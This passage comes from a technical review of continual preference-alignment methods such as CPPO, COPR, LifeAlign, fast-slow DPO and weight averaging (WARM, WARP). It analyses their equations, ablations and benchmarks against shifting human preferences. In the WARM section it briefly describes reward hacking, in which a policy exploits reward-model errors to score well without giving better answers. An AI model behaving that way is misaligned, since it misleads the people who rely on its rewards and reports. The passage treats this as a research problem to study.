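| CPPO, learned weights | 3.207 | 0.179 | −0.161 |

The top two rows differ only in whether the reward model had MAS protection. That protection removed 0.064 of the 0.144 points of forgetting, which suggests that close to half of the policy's forgetting came from the reward model and would remain if only the policy were protected.

The standard penalties all scored above plain PPO, but their results are too close to rank. Their final scores differ by at most 0.124 points, while the reported spreads for the individual methods run from 0.11 to 0.20. LwF had the lowest forgetting of the four, but its advantage over EWC and MAS was also within the spread.

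CPPO's lead on the judge's score is much larger. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 0.54 between learned CPPO and retraining means that the judge would prefer CPPO's summary about 63% of the time. Retraining scored higher on ROUGE, with 0.200 to CPPO's 0.179 over both tasks and 0.211 to 0.164 on task 2. ROUGE is a crude measure of quality, and ChatGPT scored only 0.193 on it despite getting the highest judge's score, 3.242. But Zhang and colleagues treat a loss of ROUGE during RLHF as a form of forgetting and expect a good model to do well on both measures, so by their standard CPPO did not clearly beat retraining.

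Human ratings also favoured CPPO over PPO, by a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues trained the larger GPT-2 XL with each method and collected ratings on 100 posts. The average ratings were 4.37 for PPO, 4.73 for CPPO, 4.76 for ChatGPT and 4.90 for human-written summaries. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, and the difference between CPPO and PPO had a p-value of 0.037. People rated the human summaries highest, whereas the automatic judge had scored them at 2.903, below both versions of the smaller CPPO model. The judge's scores may therefore overstate CPPO's quality. The human ratings don't compare a model before and after task 2, so they provide little evidence about forgetting.

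The ablations, which change one weight at a time, show that the two weights need each other.

| Setting | Judge's score on task 1 after task 1 | Judge's score on task 2 after task 2 | Forgetting on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.180 | 3.085 | −0.161 |
| Uniform learning weight (α = 1) | 2.837 | 2.745 | −0.031 |
| Ordinary PPO (α = 1, β = 0) | 2.629 | 2.687 | 0.080 |
| Uniform retention weight (β = 1) | 2.476 | 2.520 | 0.051 |
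| No retention penalty (β = 0) | 2.012 | 2.436 | 0.142 |

Varying α without a retention penalty was worse than ordinary PPO and made training unstable. Adding a uniform penalty restored some stability but also preserved poor answers, and scores stayed below PPO's. Varying only β improved on PPO, so selective retention is the more useful half of the method on its own.

### How much of the gain comes from less forgetting

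Most of CPPO's lead over PPO appeared before the policy began learning a second task. Learned CPPO led by 0.55 points after task 1 and by 0.60 points across both tasks after task 2. Training on cooking and travel then improved CPPO's summaries of relationship posts, which is plausible if both tasks call for similar summaries.

PPO was an unstable baseline, and its reward stopped rising steadily at around 7,000 steps during task 2. CPPO also outperformed PPO on three tasks that had no sequence of datasets: finding short paths through a graph, writing positive film reviews and summarising news articles. CPPO may therefore be a better way to train small policies in general, and remembering earlier preferences may account for only a modest part of its advantage.

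This affects the comparison with retraining, because the retraining baseline used ordinary PPO. A fairer test would retrain on both tasks with CPPO's objective. Without that test, the experiment can't show that sequential updates are better than keeping the old data and retraining on it.

Retraining did better in a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues divided the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which also comes from Reddit, into three groups of six forums, chosen so that a reward model trained on one group would do badly on another. The policy and reward model were both based on Llama-7B, and training was much more stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, learned CPPO finished with an average score of 0.890, retraining with 0.879 and PPO with 0.874. These differences are well within the reported spreads of about 0.04. Average forgetting was lowest for retraining, at 0.003, compared with 0.016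 for CPPO and 0.020 for PPO, again with wide spreads. CPPO's earlier large advantage over PPO almost disappeared with the bigger model.

Work on newer models suggests why plain PPO can retain earlier learning well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning mainly because it trains on the policy's own recent answers, which plain PPO already does. CPPO may therefore have less forgetting to prevent when the PPO baseline is stable.

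### What happens when a preference reverses

Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO with the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policy and public views changed from stage to stage, but their experiments divide the data by forum rather than by date. A judge who likes accurate, concise summaries of relationship posts will probably like them for travel posts too, so the tasks contain no deliberate reversal of preferences.

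The derivation also assumes that preferences do not reverse. In theory, CPPO penalises drift on old prompts where the old policy's answers earn high rewards. The formula uses the new reward model to identify those answers, assuming that it agrees with the old one on old prompts. If the old judges preferred long answers and the new judges prefer short ones, the two reward models would select different answers to protect, and the derivation gives no rule for choosing between them. Using MAS on the reward model makes agreement more likely, but partly by limiting the change that the developer wants.

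The published algorithm also departs from the theory by generating answers only to the current task's prompts, so it never directly measures drift on the old prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* identifies the same mismatch in continual training of image-and-text models. It shows that the loss on earlier tasks depends on how far the policy moves on those tasks, which a KL penalty on current data doesn't control. To address this, it estimates the drift on earlier tasks from changes in the model's parameters.

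On current prompts, the weights could help or hinder a reversal. Suppose 95 answers in a batch of 100 are long and score 0, while 5 are short and score 3. The average reward is 0.15, and an answer would have to score below −0.41 to count as low-reward. The long answers therefore count as normal and keep the full retention penalty, even though the new judges dislike them. A short answer gets a learning weight of 2.5 if its probability is also low enough to make it high-variance. If half the batch were short, the long answers would count as low-reward, and the most probable of them would be overfitting answers with a weaker retention penalty. CPPO's weights therefore help least in removing an old norm when the policy follows it most consistently.

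Some surveys overstate what CPPO does. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) presents it as a way to accommodate evolving human preferences. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) correctly distinguishes forgetting from conflict between old and new preferences, but also says CPPO's weighting addresses how far new data should override old. The weights depend on an answer's probability and reward, not on when people made a judgment or whether they still hold it.

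### Later tests by other researchers

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-implemented CPPO as a baseline for their own method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six preference datasets in turn, covering qualities such as instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The table averages two measures of word overlap and a language model's ratings, all on a scale of 0 to 100. Negative backward transfer means forgetting.

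| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| EWC | −8.75 | 26.09 |
| CPPO | −8.40 | 25.89 |
| Replay of old examples | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| LifeAlign | 0.91 | 37.67 |
| Joint training on all tasks | not applicable | 38.00 |

CPPO forgot less than plain sequential training but did no better than EWC, and both CPPO and EWC fell well behind replay. CPPO's final scores were also lower than replay's with Mistral and Llama models. However, replay needs access to old examples, which CPPO was designed to avoid.

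CPPO's poor result in Li and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence against the original method. They describe training all their baselines with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, but CPPO's weights require sampled answers with reward scores, and DPO uses neither. It is unclear how they adapted CPPO to this procedure, so the adaptation may explain the poor result.

In *Benchmarking Lifelong RL for LLMs at Scale*, Mohammadzadeh, Chmura and colleagues compared CPPO with PPO and DPO on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They generated synthetic preference pairs with their platform *AIF-GEN*, which can change the prompts, the preferences or both. This setup is closer than the Reddit experiments to the problem that motivated CPPO. CPPO generally scored higher than PPO during training and adapted better when the topic and preferences changed together, but on held-out data its performance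 converged to PPO's.

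## Continual preference learning without reinforcement learning

CPPO needs a reward model, a critic and a fresh batch of sampled answers for every update. Other methods avoid all three by training the policy directly on ranked answers, as DPO does, and they add some protection for earlier preferences. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found that two stages of DPO without such protection lost part of the earlier preference, and that the loss was uneven.

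### Target probabilities in COPR

COPR, short for continual optimal policy regularization, starts from a prompt and a fixed list of ranked answers. It calculates how probable each answer should be relative to the others on the list, then trains the policy to match those shares. The target, which *COPR* calls the sampling distribution, is the optimal-policy formula restricted to the list Y:

$$P^*_t(y\,|\,Y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)\, e^{A(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} \pi_{t-1}(y'|x)\, e^{A(y')/\beta}}$$

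Here π_{t−1} is the policy after the previous task and A(y) is the reward for answer y. The sum covers only the few listed answers, so COPR does not need to estimate Z(x), which sums over every possible answer.

No reward model supplies A(y). In the final version, published in 2025 at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), it depends only on the answer's rank j, from 1 for the worst to J for the best:

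$$A(y_j) = r\,\frac{2j - J - 1}{J - 1}, \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Beta}(J-1,\,2)$$

The rewards are evenly spaced between −r and r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With three answers, r averages 0.5. The even spacing imitates a reward model early in training, when its scores rise roughly in line with rank.

The table gives an example with three ranked answers, r = 0.5 and β = 0.5. In this example, the previous policy favours the answer that people rank last.

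| Answer | Previous share | A(y) | Share × exp(A/β) | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 50% | −0.5 | 0.184 | 18% |
| Middle | 30% | 0 | 0.300 | 29% |
| Best | 20% | 0.5 | 0.544 | 53% |

With r at its maximum of 1, the targets would be 4%, 16% and 80%. DPO has no such ceiling. How much the ceiling helps depends on β. When β is 0.5, one task can multiply the odds of the best answer over the worst by at most 55. When β is 0.1, the limit is nearly half a billion, so high that it hardly restricts the change.

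Because r is random, the target also doesn't depend on how much people agreed. A ranking that 95% of judges would endorse gets the same target on average as one that 51% would.

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's share and the target share, averaged over the listed answers. In the example it starts at 0.67. The 2024 preprint of *COPR* instead used a KL divergence and a fixed reward of (2j − J − 1)/J, which would have set the example's targets at 11%, 25% and 64%. The ACL paper argues that the KL divergence weights each answer by the policy's current share, so a good answer that the policy rarely gives has little influence. The code printed in the preprint computes the divergence in the opposite direction, which weights answers by their target share and avoids this problem.

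A policy could match the shares while making all three answers a thousand times less likely. COPR therefore adds an ordinary supervised loss that raises the probability of the top-ranked answer.

### Stored targets and the adjustable multiplier

After each task, COPR keeps a small sample of the prompts and answers, 5% in the main experiment, along with their target shares. The shares are only a few numbers per prompt, and storing them removes the need to keep or rerun the old model. When training on a new task begins, COPR measures the policy's error on each old task's stored targets and uses it as a threshold, d_i. The policy can then change in any way that keeps its error E_i on old task i from rising above d_i.

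A multiplier λ_i enforces each constraint. The full loss and the update to the multiplier are

$$L = \frac{L_{\mathrm{new}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(E_i - d_i)}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \ln \lambda_i \leftarrow \ln \lambda_i + \alpha\,\lambda_i\,(E_i - d_i)$$

where α is a learning rate. While the error is above its threshold, the multiplier grows and training puts more weight on the old task. Once the error falls below the threshold, the multiplier shrinks again. With one old task, a multiplier of 1 gives the new loss and the old constraint equal weight, and a multiplier of 4 gives the old constraint 80% of the total.

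This hinders learning when judges really change their minds. Suppose the policy has learned the 18%, 29% and 53% in the table, and judges then reverse the ranking. With the same r and β, the new targets are 50%, 30% and 20%. These were the policy's probabilities before the first task, so a complete reversal only undoes what it learned from that task. If the prompt is also in the stored sample, moving to the new targets raises the error on the old ones by 0.67, and the multiplier grows because the policy is learning what the judges now want. A developer who knows which judgments have changed can delete them from the sample. That is simpler than locating a norm in EWC's parameter importances, but COPR cannot identify outdated judgments on its own.

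### COPR's benchmark and results

The main benchmark trains Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (35,200 training examples), summarising Reddit posts (14,800), and continuing film reviews in a positive tone (24,900). A separate automatic scorer rates the outputs for each task from 0 to 1. In the table, replay means mixing in 5% of the old data, and forgetting is the average drop in score on the first two tasks.

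| Method | Dialogue | Summaries | Film reviews | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| IPO with replay | 0.814 | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.736 | 0.028 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | 0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| RLHF retrained on all tasks | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | not reported |

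COPR comes within 0.008 of full retraining, a gap much smaller than the reported spreads for retraining (0.04 to 0.07 on each task). It also beats DPO with replay by 0.020, but only about a sixth of that lead comes from forgetting less. Adding each method's forgetting back to its final scores shows that COPR learned the tasks better when it first trained on them. EWC forgot the least but still finished well behind because it had learned the tasks less well at first.

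The preprint reported an average of 0.774 for COPR and forgetting of 0.029, slightly worse than the 0.024 for DPO with replay. In the ACL version, COPR's forgetting is 0.019 and the figures for DPO are unchanged. COPR's forgetting is therefore 0.005 lower in the ACL version, but that gap is about the size of the reported spread for DPO, so the two methods may not differ in how much they forget.

The ablations locate COPR's advantage more precisely.

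| Version of COPR | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| No supervised loss on the best answer | 0.772 | 0.017 |
| Multiplier fixed at 1 | 0.759 | 0.028 |
| Ordinary replay instead of constraints | 0.752 | 0.025 |
| No fitting to the new targets | 0.733 | 0.044 |
| No constraints | 0.712 | 0.056 |

COPR performs about as well as DPO with replay when it uses a fixed multiplier or ordinary replay. Its target distribution therefore adds little on this benchmark without the adjustable multiplier, which balances old targets against new ones.

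Only the preprint reports results for different sizes of the stored sample. Keeping 1% of the old data, or about 500 examples from the first two tasks, gave an average of 0.764 and forgetting of 0.041. The averages for 2%, 5% and 10% were 0.778, 0.774 and 0.784, with forgetting of 0.022, 0.029 and 0.019. Since 5% did worse than 2%, differences of this size are probably noise, including the improvement between the two versions of the paper. Across four task orders, the average ranged from 0.762 to 0.784. Forgetting was highest, at 0.049, when summaries came first and film reviews last. Changing the base model had a larger effect on the average, which was 0.751 for GPT-J and 0.796 for Llama 2.

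COPR's clearest advantage over DPO with replay is the variety of its answers. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences was 0.661 for COPR, 0.419 for DPO and 0.686 for human text, which fits the argument that replay makes DPO's margins too large. Human assessors also preferred COPR's answers, but they were correcting GPT-4's ratings, so their judgments weren't independent of it.

On the Stanford preference data, split by forum, COPR averaged 0.877 with almost no forgetting (0.001). CPPO averaged 0.013 higher, but that lead is well within its reported spread. The ACL paper attributes the lead to CPPO's continually trained reward model, which it says works well on a new forum but becomes a bottleneck when the task itself changes.

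### LifeAlign's focal loss

Li and colleagues presented LifeAlign at the AAAI conference in 2026. *Beyond Static Models* lists it as a PPO method, but it trains on preference pairs with a modified DPO loss:

$$L = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m)$$

where m is the DPO margin. The squared factor shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model has already learned have little further effect on its weights. Li and colleagues write that for margins of zero or less this factor "remains close to 1", which would give uncertain pairs nearly the full DPO loss. That is wrong at zero, where the factor is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. It doesn't reach 0.9 until the margin is about −2.9, when the model strongly favours the wrong answer.

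Learning depends on the slope of the loss, which behaves differently because the factor itself changes with the margin. The last column compares this slope with that of ordinary DPO.

| Margin | Factor on the loss | Slope relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| −2 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

An uncertain pair gets 60% of the usual correction, or 25% if the software treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. A pair that the model gets clearly wrong receives slightly more than the usual correction. This should help when a norm is reversed, because a new label that contradicts a well-learned preference starts with a large negative margin. But it also helps the old label if the training data still includes a replayed copy of the old pair.

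LifeAlign replays old pairs. After each task, it adds a random 20% of the task's data to a fixed-size buffer, removing the oldest examples when the buffer is full, and then trains on the buffer and the next task together. Because examples are removed by age, the buffer eventually loses valid judgments as well as outdated ones.

### Filtering and projecting the weight changes

The second half of LifeAlign edits the weight changes after training on each task. These changes are confined to a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product the model adds to its frozen weights. LifeAlign decomposes each matrix of changes into directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and keeps the fewest directions that account for 90% of the total squared strength. If the strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, the first two account for 91%, and LifeAlign discards the others as noise.

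Next, it compares what remains with the changes from earlier tasks. It splits the new change into a part that lies in the space spanned by the earlier changes and a part at right angles to it:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{final}} = \Delta_{\perp} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\parallel}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The part of the new change at right angles to earlier changes goes into the model in full, and the overlapping part goes in at half strength. For example, if the only earlier change was (1, 0) and the new one is (−0.6, 0.8), the model receives (−0.3, 0.8).

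The part of a new change that overlaps with earlier learning can either reinforce or reverse it, although Li and colleagues describe this part as the one that conflicts. LifeAlign's projection slows both equally. If the earlier change was (1, 0), a new change of (0.6, 0.8) would strengthen the earlier preference, but LifeAlign would still halve the first number to 0.3. It would also halve a change of (−1, 0), which exactly undoes the earlier one, to (−0.5, 0).

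### How much LifeAlign gains over replay

The six datasets cover, in order, instruction following, comparison with human-written answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, helpfulness under safety rules, and truthfulness. In the comparison with CPPO, LifeAlign's final score with the Qwen model nearly matched that of joint training and was slightly higher than the 36.94 from training a separate model for each task.

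Li and colleagues report scores for each task in the extended version of their paper. LifeAlign is meant to prevent forgetting, yet in the ratings by a language model it beat replay by only 0.8 points on the first task and 1.7 on the second, the two tasks followed by the most further training. Its lead was 17.8 points on the fifth task and 8.4 on the sixth. Forgetting cannot explain the lead on the sixth task, because no training followed it. Much of LifeAlign's lead must therefore come from learning the later tasks better.

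LifeAlign's lead over replay also depends heavily on the base model. Averaged over the same three measures, the lead is 5.4 points with Qwen, 1.8 with Llama and 1.4 with Mistral. The results tables don't show how much scores vary across training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller leads are reliable.

The ablation below uses Qwen and averages the three measures. All four versions use replay.

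| Focal loss | Filtering and projection | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −4.98 | 31.63 |
| Yes | No | −2.49 | 34.50 |
| No | Yes | −0.41 | 36.21 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.91 | 37.66 |

Filtering and projection alone give 4.6 of the 6.0 points gained, and the focal loss alone gives 2.9. Filtering and projection are therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to add only one component, and they leave the DPO loss unchanged.

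### Fast and slow adapters

Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, take another approach by training two LoRA adapters on the same pairs. Their method, online fast-slow chasing DPO (OFS-DPO), updates one adapter faster than the other. If m_F and m_S are the fast and slow adapters' DPO margins, the losses on each pair are

$$L_F = -\log\sigma(m_F) - \alpha\log\sigma(m_F - m_S), \qquad L_S = -\log\sigma(m_S) + \alpha\log\sigma(m_F - m_S)$$

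The extra term rewards the fast adapter for increasing its lead over the slow one, and the slow one for reducing that lead. At regular intervals the adapters swap roles if the slow one has the lower DPO loss.

The extra term keeps training going after ordinary DPO has nearly stopped. If both margins are 3, the slope of the DPO loss is only 0.047. With α at 0.1, the extra term adds 0.05, which more than doubles the slope. Qi and colleagues count this as a benefit, and OFS-DPO beat DPO on three single tasks. On positive film reviews, for example, it won 57% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 49% for DPO. But the extra term also widens margins that are already large, which COPR and LifeAlign both try to prevent. A policy with very wide margins is harder to change when people reverse their judgment.

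For successive tasks, Qi and colleagues propose COFS-DPO, the cross-domain version of their method. It trains a separate fast adapter for each task from the same starting model and keeps a few examples of both tasks. It then uses those examples to choose what proportion of each adapter's weight change to include in the final model. Training on the second task can't damage the first adapter, so the tasks are traded off only through these two proportions. In principle, a developer could drop an outdated preference by choosing the proportions again using only examples of current judgments.

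The test uses the two groups of Reddit summaries from the CPPO experiments. A reward model trained on both tasks scores the results, and higher is better.

| Model and method | Task 1 after task 1 | Task 1 after task 2 | Task 2 after task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CPPO with heuristic weights | 5.06 | 5.41 | 4.63 |
| GPT-2, sequential DPO | 5.75 | 5.77 | 4.79 |
| GPT-2, COFS-DPO | 5.76 | 6.40 | 5.64 |
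| Llama 3, CPPO with heuristic weights | 5.12 | 5.45 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3, sequential DPO | 5.81 | 5.82 | 5.47 |
| Llama 3, COFS-DPO | 5.87 | 7.29 | 7.09 |

Scores on task 1 rose with both models for every method Qi and colleagues tested. Even plain sequential DPO, which has no protection against forgetting, improved slightly. The experiment therefore can't show that COFS-DPO prevents forgetting, though they interpret its large gains on task 1 as superior memory. The experiment does show that combining two adapters improved summaries of both kinds.

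The comparison also favours COFS-DPO because it is the only method that uses examples of both tasks together. With GPT-2, keeping 100 examples in total gave a task 1 score of 5.99 and keeping 500 gave 6.40, but larger samples did not improve it further. Qi and colleagues don't report results for DPO with the same examples replayed, or for joint training on both tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the adapters and how much from the extra data.

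*$\phi$-DPO* (2026) uses a form of DPO to prevent forgetting in general, in models that handle images and text. The previous policy serves as the reference, and the preference pairs rank an output that retains earlier learning above one that has forgotten it. Success at this wouldn't show that a model can adapt when people's preferences change. Among the methods tested on human preference data, LifeAlign has the strongest recent results, though nobody has compared it directly with COPR or COFS-DPO.

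### Benchmarks without changes of mind

All these papers cite changing human preferences as their motivation, but none of their benchmarks contains a preference that people later reversed. COPR's three tasks, for example, are different kinds of writing. A person who wants a concise summary can also want a cheerful film review, so a perfect model could satisfy every label in the sequence.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of task order by running their six datasets forwards, backwards and shuffled, and treated stable scores as a strength. That is reasonable for unrelated tasks. But if the sequence represented a change in people's values, reversing it would change which answers were correct at the end, and a model that scored the same on the original labels in either order would have failed to update.

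Li and colleagues criticise the CPPO and COPR benchmarks for having too few tasks to capture shifts in values. Their own benchmark is broader, but the added datasets don't reverse earlier preferences. Its harmlessness and helpfulness preferences can conflict, though. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, training on harmlessness pairs left accuracy on helpfulness pairs at only 38.1%, and subsequent training on helpfulness raised it to 57.8%. Even in this case, people want both qualities at once, and the model has to balance them.

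The scoring has the same limitation. Li and colleagues' language-model judge and word-overlap measures both compare responses with fixed reference answers, so they would penalise a model for dropping an abandoned norm. *Beyond Static Models* likewise finds no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment that includes conflicting norms, and describes COPR's benchmark as small and not yet widely used.

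Simulated preference changes, as in *PEARL* and *AIF-GEN*, come closer. These tests are useful because they have a known correct answer, but the researchers decide what changes and how abruptly. Real changes of judgment may be gradual, limited to some people, or hard to distinguish from inconsistency.

Some studies have tracked people's judgments over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings of a model's answers after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on people's moral choices and tested them on the same people's later choices. For one group of participants, the models' errors grew significantly over time in three of four settings. These revisions are closer to supersession than anything in the COPR or LifeAlign benchmarks, because the same person judges at different times.

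Ratings can change without preferences changing. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tuned an AI evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas and then collected a second wave of ratings. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the rating of an unchanged control idea rose by 0.44 points, so the higher scores weren't evidence of progress. If raters become more generous to all answers by the same amount, the order of any two answers stays the same, and a reward model trained on pairs has nothing to relearn. A benchmark for changing preferences would therefore need repeated comparisons of the same pairs rather than repeated ratings of single answers.

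## Experiments with averaging old and new model weights

COFS-DPO trained two adapters separately and then chose how much of each to keep. Developers can do much the same with whole models by averaging their parameters. This requires the old model but none of the old preference pairs. If the two models have parameters φ₁ and φ₂, the merged model is

$$\phi = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_1 + \lambda\,\phi_2$$

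where λ is the second model's share. The result is the same size as either original, so it costs no more to run.

### When averaged weights make a working model

The success of weight averaging is surprising because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, suppose a small reward model has two hidden units. Unit 1 measures accuracy and adds it to the score, and unit 2 measures length and subtracts it. In a second model, the units have swapped roles. Both models compute accuracy minus length, so averaging their scores changes nothing. Averaging their parameters, however, produces two units that each measure a mixture of accuracy and length and have an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged model scores every answer 0.

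Networks trained separately from scratch can differ in this way, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually stay close enough together to avoid the problem. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this for reward models, finding that a merged model's accuracy was at least the weighted average of the two original models' accuracies. It also reports that this result does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

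Even when merging works, averaging two models' parameters can give different results from averaging their scores. In the next example, two reward models each multiply every feature by two weights, one in each layer. Both models reward accuracy, with both accuracy weights at 1. Only the first rewards length, and the second has both length weights at 0. Answer A has an accuracy of 1 and a length of 0, and answer B an accuracy of 0.6 and a length of 1.

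| Model | Effect of length | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average of the scores | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Average of the parameters | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 | 0.85 |

Averaging the scores favours B, and averaging the parameters favours A. In a simplified two-layer model analysed by Ramé and colleagues, if a share p of the models has learned a feature, averaging scores gives the feature a strength of p and averaging parameters gives it p². They argue that averaging the parameters of networks with L layers would give p to the power L. Averaging parameters thus favours features that the models have in common.

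### Weight-averaged reward models

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, uses this effect against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model to earn high scores without giving better answers. Ramé and colleagues train M reward models on the same preference pairs and average them equally:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The runs differ in the order of the pairs, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the fraction of units randomly switched off during training). Some also start from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. The models have to differ somewhat because averaging identical models would have no effect.

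The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, supplied the preference labels, and much smaller PaLM models were the reward models. Averaging the weights of two reward models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from policies that had not generated the training data. All the plotted accuracies are between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run helped less than averaging separate runs.

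Weight averaging and score averaging differed more clearly after the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the score average did and was more accurate on the new summaries. This fits the p² rule, because each run memorises somewhat different errors.

Averaging produced much larger gains in reinforcement learning. A policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further, but the best policy was no better. PaLM-L both labelled the training pairs and judged these comparisons, so the win rate reflects PaLM-L's preferences, and human judges might have chosen the policy less often.

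Averaging preserves biases that all the reward models share. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every model relies on the length of a summary, the merged model probably will too. They also suggest that WARM could combine reward models trained on different datasets and support evolving preferences, but they tested neither idea.

### Weight-averaged policies

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, apply averaging to the policy at three stages of RLHF. The first stage replaces the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy. After every training step,

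$$\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} + \mu\,\theta$$

where θ is the current policy and μ is normally 0.01. The starting model's direct share of the reference is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The KL penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves but puts little limit on how far it eventually goes. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 when β was 0.1 and at −0.46 when β was 0.01. The moving reference allowed higher rewards than either.

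The second stage merges policies trained in parallel from the same start, each with its own moving reference. If δ₁ and δ₂ are their changes from the start and Ω is the angle between those changes, the merged policy is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{slerp}} = \theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

WARP merges policies by spherical interpolation, applied separately to each layer. The weight changes being merged were almost at right angles to each other. For changes of (1, 0) and (0, 1), an ordinary average gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, while spherical interpolation gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1. The merged policies earned higher rewards than the originals, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

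Spherical interpolation would be a poor way to combine policies trained on opposite preferences. When the two weight changes are 170° apart, the formula multiplies each by 5.7. The opposed parts cancel, but the small component they share grows from 0.09 to 1. The main WARP experiments avoided this problem because their policies all trained against the same reward model and differed only in prompt order. Ramé and colleagues also report that WARP can handle diverse objectives, but diverse objectives are not necessarily opposed.

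The third stage moves the merged policy part of the way back to where the iteration began:

$$\theta^{\eta} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{slerp}}$$

Lowering η reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward, so it gave better trade-offs between the two than stopping training early. The averaged model with η = 0.3 became the starting model for another iteration.

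Ramé and colleagues tested the full procedure on Google's open model Gemma 7B, training two policies in each of five iterations. The table shows average preference scores against two Mistral models, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better".

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single run with moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first iteration | 0.23 | 0.13 |
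| WARP, third iteration | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth iteration | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gains stopped after the third iteration. By then the procedure had used 46,000 training steps across six runs, about five times the 9,000 steps of one standard run, so extra computation may account for part of the improvement. The third-iteration policy beat Google's Gemma 1.1 on all six reported benchmarks, including 66.8 to 55.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But Gemma 1.1 is a separate release, so the comparison does not show how much WARP's policy had forgotten since its starting point.

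The reward model stayed the same in every iteration. If judges had reversed a norm between iterations, moving back toward the starting weights would have slowed the update. Suppose one parameter represents the norm, with a value of 1 for the old judgment, and every new run moves it all the way to −1. With η at 0.3, the next three starting models would have values of 0.40, −0.02 and −0.31. A developer could release the merged policy before the third stage, but would lose whatever that stage protects.

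### Recovering abilities lost in RLHF

Returning part of the way to an earlier model can also restore skills that RLHF damages. Researchers call this damage the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to be helpful and harmless by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own highest-scoring answers. As the reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got worse. They then interpolated between the model before RLHF, θ₀, and the model after it, θ:

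$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging the old and new model weights gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skills than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, L2 penalties, LoRA and training the model to match its earlier outputs.

Averaging beat replay on two of three benchmarks, although the replayed text was up to four times the size of the RLHF data. In Li and colleagues' preference experiments, however, replay was the strongest of the standard methods. The difference is probably due to the amount of old data. The replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, whereas a developer can easily replay 5% or 20% of an old preference dataset. Averaging may therefore lose its advantage over replay when the aim is to preserve old preferences.

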